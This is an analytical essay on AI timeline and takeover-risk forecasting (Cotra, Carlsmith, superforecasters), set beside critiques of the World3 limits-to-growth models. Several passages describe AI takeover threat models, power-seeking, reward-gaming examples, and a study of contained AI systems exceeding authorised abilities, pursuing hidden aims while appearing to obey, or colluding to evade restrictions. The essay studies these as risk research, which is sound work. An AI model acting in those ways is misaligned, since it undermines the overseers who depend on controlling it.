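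Crox ended with three scenarios for when AI will be able to do everything. In the aggressive scenario this happens by the end of 2026, in the central one in 2027 or 2028, and in the conservative one in about 2035. His mean date was 2030. With less than a month of 2026 left, the aggressive scenario looks wrong.

### How fast algorithms improve

Several other estimates are close to a tripling every year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, cites three: Epoch's finding that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months (2.8-fold a year), an estimate of about threefold by Gundlach and colleagues, and "maybe ~4x/year" from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. The essay treats the three as independent, but Amodei presented his figure as a guess. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts the gain at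 about sixfold a year. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, that faster algorithmic progress shortens the 11.7 years to 9.

Part of the disagreement may come from the method of measurement. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that some techniques help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the newer model with the older algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new algorithms seem about three times as efficient. But in a run of the 2025 size, they might be only 2.5 times as efficient.

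Davidson was asking whether AI could improve itself very quickly without more computing power, but his point also applies to compute-anchored models, which multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency as if the two were independent. If some of the measured efficiency gains exist only because training runs have grown, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. A forecaster who lowered only the compute trend would then predict too early a date.

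Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026 suggest that algorithms have contributed more than Epoch's figures imply. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before further training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than outsiders had guessed. Growth of 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3 would reach about 2 × 10²⁶ operations by 2026, and the same growth from GPT-4, which took roughly 3 × 10²⁵ in 2023, would pass 10²⁷. Other companies may have trained larger models, so this doesn't refute the trend, but the Claude models reached the frontier with less compute than it implies.

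Epoch attributes a little under half of the growth in effective compute to algorithms, measured on a logarithmic scale. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for perhaps 60 or 80 percent of overall progress, and according to Faisal, Kaplan also thinks they have contributed more than compute. If a forecaster got the total right but divided it wrongly between compute and algorithms, the forecast date would not change. But the forecast would be harder to trust for later years, because companies announce data centres long before they open, while nobody can count future discoveries in advance.

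Kaplan's figures also cast doubt on effective compute as a single measure of ability. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost the same pretraining loss, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems. An estimate of efficiency based on pretraining loss would miss nearly all of this progress.

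The two measures diverged again in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss at OpenAI had fallen about seven times faster since early that year than from 2022 through 2025. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that measures of the models' capabilities showed no equivalent acceleration. Researchers do not agree on why.

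### Objections to the method

Some critics had rejected the whole approach long before these figures were available. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not trust the anchors and expected some new way of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He also argued that Cotra's date was too late, because either existing methods would succeed sooner than she thought or researchers would find better ones well before the 2050s.

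The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist thought Cotra's model was mostly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computation, would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper, somebody will eventually be able to afford enough of it to simulate evolution. Nostalgebraist added in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". Nordhaus had made a similar criticism of World2, another complicated model that depended heavily on one or two numbers, when he changed its population growth and the collapse disappeared.

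Alexander concedes the general point to Nostalgebraist but defends the model. He argues that Moore's law was one background assumption among many, and that Cotra still had to calculate when enough computation would be available. He responds to Yudkowsky that progress has been smooth and no new paradigm has appeared. He also argues that the strangest anchors hardly matter, because the highest and lowest cancel out. If Cotra had used only the most plausible anchor, a network like the human brain with a horizon of hours to days, her result would barely have changed. Alexander is impressed that, with two numbers corrected, the 2020 forecast would still look good six years later.

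The fact that the errors cancelled out is weak evidence for the method. An economist who averaged a forecast of economic collapse with one of unlimited growth might get a sensible growth rate, but that would be little reason to trust the next forecast made that way. Alexander concedes that Cotra may just have been lucky.

Critics of Alexander's defence on new paradigms point to the reasoning models that appeared around 2024, which use more computation when answering. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Some of the recent progress therefore came from a source that Cotra's formula does not count. Others reply that the gain is mostly a single step, because beyond some point running a model for longer costs more than hiring a person. Alexander knew about this change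 and thought it too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. The scores of o1 and o3 suggest that it was larger than he thought, although they do not show a change as fundamental as the one Yudkowsky predicted.

A bigger problem is that Alexander compares the corrected forecast with other forecasts, because nobody has yet built the kind of AI whose arrival the model predicts. He says 2030 matches "the current vibes". But Crox had also lowered the requirement in light of recent AI systems, and many forecasters had moved their dates for the same reason, so their agreement is unsurprising and does little to validate the model.

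Alexander also argues that METR's measurements rule out the neural network anchor with the shortest horizon, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not transformative. This argument seems to confuse two quantities. METR's time horizon is the length of task a trained system can complete. In Cotra's model, horizon length is the amount of data developers need to judge a change during training, as Epoch AI explains. A system that learns from quick feedback might still complete long tasks, so METR's results don't rule out that anchor.

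Cotra also attached her uncertainty to the wrong inputs. She gave the compute requirement a wide probability distribution but used single values for how fast prices fell and algorithms improved. At 3.6-fold annual growth, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by 1.8 years, while an error in the growth rate lengthens or shortens the whole period before it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI risk, concluded that the single values made the model overconfident, and correctly expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed. She gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Cotra let readers vary her assumptions, but a formal sensitivity analysis with a realistic range for algorithmic progress would probably have shown how much the forecast depended on it.

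### Why the error made the forecast too late

The economists accused the World3 team of making the future look too bleak by underestimating technical progress. Better technology can postpone or prevent the collapse in World3, but it brings the forecast event closer in a compute-anchored model. Cotra also underestimated technical progress, so her forecast date was too late.

For people who think advanced AI will be dangerous, the error made the forecast too reassuring. Critics of AI forecasts therefore cannot reuse the 1970s argument unchanged. They may be right that a modeller has guessed a parameter, but they still have to show which way the guess is likely to be wrong. Alexander makes a similar point about people who respond to an uncertain forecast by assuming that nothing unusual will happen. In 2020, uncertainty about algorithms was as good a reason to expect AI earlier as to expect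 it later.

### What the data can and cannot validate

Cotra's forecasts of spending and prices have held up against later data, but those data cover only a few years. If physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year for 11.7 years from GPT-3's level, the largest training run would take about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Crox expected energy to become a serious constraint at around 10²⁹, and the supply of chips and data at around 10³⁰. The trend could therefore break just as it approached the requirement. For algorithmic progress, the data have refuted Cotra's figure but have not established a replacement.

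Only the lifetime anchor for the compute requirement has been tested, and only partly. Crox put the effective compute of leading systems in late 2024 at about 10²⁷, and at roughly tenfold growth a year they would have reached that anchor's median of 10²⁸ by the end of 2025. AI has not yet changed the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so 10²⁸ was probably too low. Fast growth makes the choice of anchor less important, since closing the gap between the lifetime and genome anchors takes 9.8 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 5.3 years at 10.7-fold. But that calculation assumes that some affordable amount of effective compute would be enough. Cotra's 10 percent probability that all her anchors were far too low was a judgement.

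## Estimates of the probability of an AI takeover

Anyone who estimates the probability of an AI takeover has to rely on judgement for nearly all of the numbers, as Cotra did for some of hers. The best-known detailed estimate is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which multiplies the conditional probabilities of six premises. Carlsmith, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, said that readers should hold the numbers very lightly and that he offered them mainly to help people disagree productively.

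### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's premises concern AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith considered the years up to 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live that long.

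1. Timelines (65 percent): it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. Incentives (80 percent): people have strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty (40 percent): it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. High-impact failures (65 percent): some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
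5. Disempowerment (40 percent): this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe (95 percent): the loss of power drastically reduces the value of humanity's future.

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

or about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. His note on the change gives no new figures for the premises, but the old ones show roughly where the change must have come from. Even certainty about Timelines and Incentives would raise the product only to 9.9 percent. Carlsmith must therefore have become more pessimistic about at least one of the later premises, or about routes to catastrophe that the six premises do not cover.

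He based his figure for Timelines on investigations at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. His main doubt about Incentives was that collections of specialised programs might do the same work without planning or strategic awareness. He found Alignment difficulty harder to think about. Developers select systems by how they behave, without directly controlling or understanding their objectives, but he thought penalising power-seeking during training might remove much of it. On High-impact failures, he expected smaller accidents to give warning but was pessimistic about international coordination. He thought Disempowerment less likely than not because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of control over the world. He admitted that he had not thought very much about Catastrophe.

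"Measurement without data" describes these probability estimates better than it described World3. Carlsmith's reasons make 40 percent a sensible estimate for Disempowerment, but they are also consistent with 20 or 60 percent.

### How far the product moves

The table shows what happens to the product when a single premise moves by ten percentage points, and then when all six move together.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Product if 10 points lower | Product if 10 points higher |
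|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| Incentives | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |
| All six | | 1.6% | 12.7% |

No single change moves the product by more than a quarter, but moving all six probabilities in the same direction gives a nearly eightfold range. A forecaster's errors could easily all be in the same direction. For example, someone who underestimates AI companies' carelessness will probably give several premises too low a probability.

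Carlsmith did a similar sensitivity analysis with his own low and high figures, and the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. His central estimate also moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

This matters less if the conclusion is loose. Carlsmith said his main point was that the risk is "disturbingly substantive", and many people would say that of a 1 percent chance of losing control of the world. The Meadows team defended World3 similarly, saying they trusted the shape of its curves more than the dates. But they could run their model with different numbers to see whether it still produced a collapse. Carlsmith's conclusion holds only if none of his six probabilities is close to zero, and multiplying them cannot show that.

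### No record to check against

Nordhaus could cite a century of productivity figures to support his view that World2 left out technical progress, but a critic who doubts the 40 percent estimate for Disempowerment has no such figures to replace it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers extrapolating from deaths caused by AI, as analysts have done with deaths from terrorism. But AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and even a trend would describe today's AI rather than the future systems that people worry about.

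Nobody can backcast a single probability either, and waiting until 2070 would do little to show whether it was right. Suppose someone thinks that 1 percent and 10 percent are equally likely to be the right estimate. If no catastrophe happens, their confidence in the 1 percent estimate should rise only from 50 percent to 52 percent (0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90)).

*Russell's Teapot* (2026), an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, goes further by counting fears of human extinction among the AI industry's unfalsifiable predictions and putting the burden of proof on the people who make them. This is only partly fair to Carlsmith's argument. He set a date, and anybody could notice a trillion dollars of damage or the arrival of the systems he describes. If such systems have not appeared by 2070, the scenario will have failed at its first premise. But nobody could observe whether 65 percent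 was the right probability for that premise.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not act on such estimates because nobody can justify them to a sceptic. They consider three possible ways to justify them.

Inductive estimates start from past cases. An insurer, for example, predicts a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different comparison group might change the estimate by 20 percent, which insurers can tolerate. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

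Deductive estimates start from a theory that both sides trust. For example, astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of observed small ones, and can calculate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable theory for technology and government. They object that forecasts comparing AI with the brain, as Cotra's does, rest on much weaker assumptions and do not address loss of control.

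That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that even a good forecasting record is almost no evidence of skill with rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1 percent, even for one-in-a-million events. A judge would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, the Brier score. The number needed grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ for the first rule and 1/ε⁶ for the second, where ε is the lowest probability the cautious forecaster will give. With a floor of 10 percent, which is closer to Carlsmith's revised estimate, the same formulas give about ten thousand and a million, still more forecasts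 than any forecaster of AI risk has on record.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who already worry about AI are more likely to work on it or to take up forecasting, and Carlsmith says this of himself and his friends. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the high end of the range. Narayanan and Kapoor find arguments for a bias in the opposite direction less persuasive and do not discuss them. In their view, people who want governments to restrict others' freedom must justify their estimates first.

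The essay makes a strong case against treating a figure such as 5 percent as a measurement, but its advice to governments does not follow as easily. It tells policymakers to reject restrictions on AI development and says that such restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader commented beneath the essay that the uncertainty applies to this claim too. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to know that restrictions would raise it. The essay's rule about who bears the burden of justification is a political principle, and a government could reasonably adopt a different one for dangers it could not reverse.

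### What people get from giving a number

Carlsmith replies to this kind of scepticism that people's actions often express "bets" about the future even when they make no forecast. A government that allows companies to build more powerful AI is acting as if the danger were small enough to be worth the benefits. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an online discussion of Carlsmith's draft, a commenter restated his 5 percent as 95 percent confidence that no such disaster would happen by 2070, and thought that was a lot of confidence. Both points show that declining to give a number does not avoid the question, though they do not show which number is right.

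Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied directly to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). Hickman argues that numerical forecasts make people accountable, because others can check whose forecasts of AI progress are consistently right. This is a good argument for forecasting AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support. It is much weaker for forecasting takeover, because there is no series of outcomes to check those forecasts against.

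Numerical estimates help people see where they disagree. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave the same figures as Carlsmith for Incentives, Alignment difficulty and High-impact failures. But he put Timelines at 25 percent, Disempowerment at 20 percent and Catastrophe at 50 percent, which gave an overall estimate of 0.5 percent, a tenth of Carlsmith's. If they had only called the risk "serious" or "low", a reader might have wrongly guessed that they disagreed about how hard it is to align AI.

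A single percentage also hides how much evidence supports it. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence supports a star with a strength of 1/6, because only one side is known to have one. A star is plausible to the extent of 4/6, because only two sides are known to be blank. Asked for a probability, you might say 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have stars. Lohn would ask experts for the strength of the evidence for and against catastrophe as well as for a probability. An expert who says 25 percent might have strong evidence, 25 percent for catastrophe and 75 percent against. An expert with 0.1 percent for, 0.3 percent against and 99.6 percent ignorance might also say 25 percent, since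 0.1 is a quarter of 0.4.

This would make Carlsmith's figures easier to interpret, because an estimate of 40 percent for Disempowerment could come from either kind of expert. The figures would still be no easier to act on, because the ignorant expert's evidence is compatible with almost any risk, and someone using Lohn's method must still judge how strong the evidence is.

### Thorstad's objection to the premises

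The philosopher David Thorstad questions these numbers by criticizing the reasoning behind Alignment difficulty and High-impact failures. Carlsmith and others rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this conflates claims of very different strength. Power may well be useful for many goals, but it does not follow that many AI systems would pursue it, much less that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

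Developers have produced systems with the wrong goals. Some wanted a program to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the red block's height, but it turned the red block on its end. Another program learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that no known example comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument needs. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not, and gave moral reasons.

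That exchange is weak evidence, because a model that can recognise the right answer may still act differently with real power. Thorstad himself notes that a system planning to disempower people would have reason to hide it. His distinction between seeking some power and seeking all of it is more useful. Anyone who gives a high probability to Disempowerment needs an argument that AI systems would seek all of it, and examples of red blocks and keys do not show this. Thorstad argues that the mathematical theorems about power-seeking do not show it either.

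A claim can be fairly probable without having been established, and Carlsmith gave the Alignment difficulty premise a probability of only 40 percent. In his review of the report, Thorstad gave that premise 0.1 percent and Disempowerment 0.5 percent, for an overall risk of 0.00002 percent. His objections are a reason to go below Carlsmith's figures, but going as low as 0.1 percent would require positive evidence that alignment is easy.

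### The bias from multiplying stages

Several of Carlsmith's critics think his method underestimates the risk. Some call this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Carlsmith himself describes how it can arise. To estimate Disempowerment, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage. Such a world probably has careless companies and weak governments, which also make disempowerment more likely. A forecaster who pictures an ordinary world instead will give too low a figure. People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the combined probability.

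The effect of a forecaster's reluctance to assign high probabilities depends on which outcome the forecaster divides into stages. Suppose a forecaster never gives any stage a probability above 80 percent. If disaster requires six stages, its probability is at most 0.8⁶, or 26 percent. If the forecaster instead lists six things that must all go right for humanity to be safe, the probability of safety is at most 26 percent, and the risk is at least 74 percent.

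Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who put the risk above 77 percent, thinks it more natural to treat survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland similarly argues that Carlsmith should ask how people could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how they might avoid catastrophe. People who survive one dangerous system may still have to deal with the next.

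Carlsmith tested his figures by shortening the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent. The product is 4.6 percent, almost the same as before. This is some reassurance, though he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in terms of six premises. He also accepted that catastrophe could happen without every premise being true, and would have added a percentage point or two for that. Using fewer premises can also mislead, because a forecaster who goes straight to the conclusion may overlook how many things have to happen first.

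Uncertainty about the premises can also make an average look alarming. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's essay for a forecasting contest, argued that averages mislead when a forecaster's uncertainty about each probability spans several orders of magnitude. If there is a one in ten chance that the true risk is 40 percent and a nine in ten chance that it is 1 percent, the average is 4.9 percent, although the risk is most likely 1 percent. Bates gave a best estimate of about 1.6 percent and thought the true risk was probably below 3 percent. The average is still the better guide for somebody who has to decide now how much to spend on safety, because the unlikely high-risk case accounts for most of the expected harm. Bates's point would matter more if research could soon show which case is real.

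### Superforecasters on the same premises

The company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events such as elections and wars, about Carlsmith's premises. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, paid for the exercise. The forecasters first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and in May 2023 could revise their answers one last time. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the medians of their final answers.

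| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' figures give a 42 percent chance that dangerous systems will be feasible, tempting to build and hard to align, twice Carlsmith's 21 percent. But if all three conditions hold, their figures give only a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 25 percent on his. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people would contain the damage, including whether the argument's premises allow enough for correction.

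Some of the disagreement between Carlsmith and the superforecasters is about values. Carlsmith thinks that whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe is largely an ethical question, on which forecasting skill carries little authority. Replacing the superforecasters' estimate for that premise with his 95 percent would raise the product of their estimates for all the premises from 0.2 to 0.5 percent, which is still a tenth of his.

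The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1 percent, five times the product of their median estimates for each stage. The bias from multiplying stages could explain this gap, but so could the use of medians. Suppose three people estimate two steps. One gives 10 and 100 percent, another gives 100 and 10, and the last gives 10 and 10. The median for each step is 10 percent, so multiplying the medians gives 1 percent. But two of the three people have a product of 10 percent, so the median product is 10 percent. Good Judgment asked the forecasters whether their direct estimates differed from their multiplied ones, which is the right test because it compares each person's two answers.

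Carlsmith moved only a little towards the forecasters' numbers. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. But he conceded that higher figures from them would have made him more confident, so to be consistent he had to become somewhat less confident in response to their lower ones.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

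The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, had already held a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament, which ran from June through October 2022 and brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI and nuclear war. The organisers paid participants for persuading one another as well as for forecasting.

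The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. Only a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates above 1 percent. These figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because he asked about an earlier date and about people permanently losing power, which could happen without extinction.

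Few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that there was little evidence to change their minds. Another explanation is that the participants did not argue much. One participant, commenting on Carlsmith's post about the superforecasters, said that their subgroup hardly debated and that people put much less effort into the estimates than later accounts suggested.

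### What near-term accuracy shows

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent.

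Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the results don show that the experts' higher estimates of extinction risk deserve more trust. Both groups had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. The Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy and their long-term estimates for every risk it examined. With only 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur, the scores may not have separated skill from luck.

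The AI results settle little of the disagreement over Carlsmith's premises. Underestimating AI progress most directly affects the Timelines premise, which the superforecasters who reviewed his report already put at 80 percent. Raising that to 100 percent would increase the product of their probabilities from 0.21 to 0.26 percent. Faster progress could also affect the later premises, since Carlsmith thinks it would leave people less time to learn from smaller failures. He and the superforecasters differ most on those premises, but none of the AI questions that the Institute describes as resolved tested that effect.

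### Measuring behaviour instead

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. It recommends, among other things, that researchers try to estimate the probability that each promising method of controlling AI would work. Such estimates could eventually replace some of the guesswork in High-impact failures and Disempowerment.

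*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) introduces a score for AI systems and tests whether it predicts failures. Because letting a system escape control would be unsafe, the researchers used contained scenarios. Depending on the scenario, a system could expand its abilities beyond what people had authorised, undermine rival systems, pursue a hidden aim while appearing to obey, or join with other systems to get round a restriction. These tests could show the score to be wrong, and Carlsmith's figures have never been tested in this way. However, the score measures how systems behave in a simulation, and a takeover would also depend on how companies and governments responded.

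## How the Sussex group and others tested World3 as a whole

Much of Nordhaus's review criticised individual equations, and Forrester replied that only the behaviour of the whole model could show whether they were reasonable. That reply did not answer the criticism from researchers at the Science Policy Research Unit, because they ran the complete models.

Their book came out in Britain in 1973 as *Thinking about the Future* and in the United States as *Models of Doom* (Cole, 1973). Thirteen people wrote its 14 chapters, and many of them were not economists by training. Marie Jahoda, who chaired the project, was a social psychologist, Sam Cole was a mathematical physicist, and Robert Curnow was a mathematician. Christopher Freeman, who had founded the Unit, was an economist, and Keith Pavitt had studied engineering before economics.

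In July 1972 Dennis and Donella Meadows visited Sussex and gave the group technical reports on World3, so it did not have to rely on the popular book as the first reviewers had. MacNeil reports that Dennis Meadows left with the impression that his hosts generally agreed with him. They agreed that population and industry cannot grow exponentially for ever on a finite planet, but they thought the physical limits were less pressing than the MIT team believed, and that the collapse in the model came from the way the team had built it.

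### What Cole and Curnow changed

Cole first examined the sources of the models' data. According to *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, he found that the only real data in World2 seemed to be the world's population in 1900 and 1970, and he thought the data behind World3's extra equations were no better. He also objected that the MIT team had inferred changes over time from differences between countries at a single date, as it did for the curve of resource use.

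In *An evaluation of the world models*, Cole and Curnow (1973) then tested how the models behaved. The outcome depended heavily on the parameters, above all the rate of technical progress. Freeman wrote that continuing progress in every part of the model postponed the catastrophes indefinitely. Robert Boyd had already prevented the collapse in World2 by adding technology to the model.

The world model that the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina built to answer *The Limits to Growth* also depends on this rate. It assumed that technical progress would raise productivity by 0.5 to 1.5 percent a year, depending on the sector. *Global Models, World Futures, and Public Policy*, OTA's 1982 review for the United States Congress, reports that when the modellers let that progress fall to zero between 1980 and 2000, the economies of Africa and Asia in the model collapsed at some point between 1990 and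 2020. The Sussex result therefore shows that the MIT team's choice of rate needed much better evidence than most of its other choices, though it does not show that the rate was wrong.

Cole and Curnow also split the world into developed and developing countries, and got results inconsistent with those for a single world. Averaging can cause this problem in any nonlinear model. Suppose that 10 people in every thousand die each year where food is adequate or plentiful, and 40 in every thousand where people have half the food they need. If half the world's people have half the food they need and the other half have one and a half times what they need, the death rate is 25 per thousand. But the average person has exactly enough, so a model with one region gives a death rate of 10 per thousand.

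A model with several regions can also produce a different kind of disaster from World3's. Mihajlo Mesarovic and Eduard Pestel built a ten-region model for the Club of Rome. According to OTA, when current trends continued in that model, food grew steadily more expensive and South Asia suffered mass starvation. Mesarovic and Pestel warned that regional collapses could eventually spread to the rich countries, but this would be a slower and more uneven process than the collapse in World3.

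The Sussex group argued, in a passage that Cassen and Cointe quote, that the MIT team's capital equations made overshoot and collapse typical of the model. If this was right, the fault lay in the form of the equations, and better parameter values would not have been enough to correct it.

### Changing a number and changing an equation

The difference is easiest to see with a single resource. Nordhaus thought World2 contained enough resources for 400 years at the current rate of use. If use grows by 4 percent a year, they last

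ln(1 + 0.04 × 400) / 0.04 = 71 years

The size of the stock is a parameter, and doubling it gives only 87 years.

The calculation also contains an equation:

resource use = output × resource use per unit of output

So far the last term has been constant, and resource use has grown as fast as output. A critic can replace the constant with a quantity that falls every year, as it does when manufacturers learn to make the same goods with less metal. With output still growing by 4 percent a year, the original stock then lasts much longer:

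| Yearly fall in resource use per unit of output | How long the stock lasts |
|---|---|
| None | 71 years |
| 2% | 110 years |
| 3% | 161 years |
| 4% | 400 years |
| 5% | for ever |

At 4 percent, the savings cancel the growth of output, and the supply again lasts 400 years. At 5 percent, total use shrinks by 1 percent a year, and all future use equals only 100 years' worth at the original rate.

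The MIT team doubled the resources, saw another collapse and called the result robust, but doubling the resources makes little difference when use is growing exponentially. The Sussex group made the collapse disappear by changing the assumption that use must grow exponentially.

The new equation also needs evidence. Output that grows by 4 percent a year from 1970 is about 180 times as large by 2100. To keep total resource use constant until then, people would have to cut resource use per unit of output to about half a percent of its 1970 level, and over the full 400 years to roughly a ten-millionth. A few decades of steady improvement are good evidence for a few more, but they can't show that reductions this large are possible.

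### Later sensitivity studies

Vermeulen and de Jongh examined World3's sensitivity in 1976. MacNeil cites them as criticizing the model for being "very sensitive" to small changes in its numbers. Changes to parameters that affect growth rates have much larger effects than doubling a stock, which made little difference in the earlier example.

Industrial capital, for instance, grows by the difference between investment and wear, which is much smaller than either. In an invented example, industry invests 33 percent of its output, needs $3 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, and uses machines that last 14 years. New investment adds 11 percent to the capital stock each year and wear removes 7.1 percent, so capital grows by 3.9 percent. If each of the three starting figures is 10 percent less favourable, investment adds only 9 percent, wear removes 7.9 percent, and growth drops to 1.1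 percent. After fifty years, industry is 1.7 times its original size instead of 6.6 times. A modeller who had to guess these figures could easily be wrong by 10 percent.

Hayes points out in *American Scientist* that the MIT team had not done a statistical analysis of the errors in its inputs. *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, 2019) found that the model's sensitivity was high but its trends were stable. This partly supports the team's trust in the shape of its curves. But it doesn't answer the Sussex group, because varying the numbers in a given set of equations cannot show what would happen with different equations. The depletion example shows how much the choice of equations can matter.

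### Running the models from the past

Cole and Curnow also tried two kinds of backcast. They ran the models backwards, and they started a model at an earlier date and ran it forwards. According to *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, the backward runs gave unrealistic pictures of the past. A run that started in 1850 instead of 1900 ended in collapse in 1970, when the real world was still growing.

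A backward run can go wrong even if the equations are right. The glass that fills to 300 millilitres, with the gap halving each second, is again a useful example. After three seconds it holds 262.5 millilitres. Working backwards, we double the gap at each step, which correctly gives an empty glass at the start. But if we had measured 270 millilitres instead, the same calculation would give a starting level of 60. The error grows from 7.5 to 60 millilitres because a negative feedback loop shrinks differences when run forwards, so it enlarges them when run backwards. The world models have many such loops, and nobody knew their stocks very accurately, so their strange results for the past are fairly weak evidence against them.

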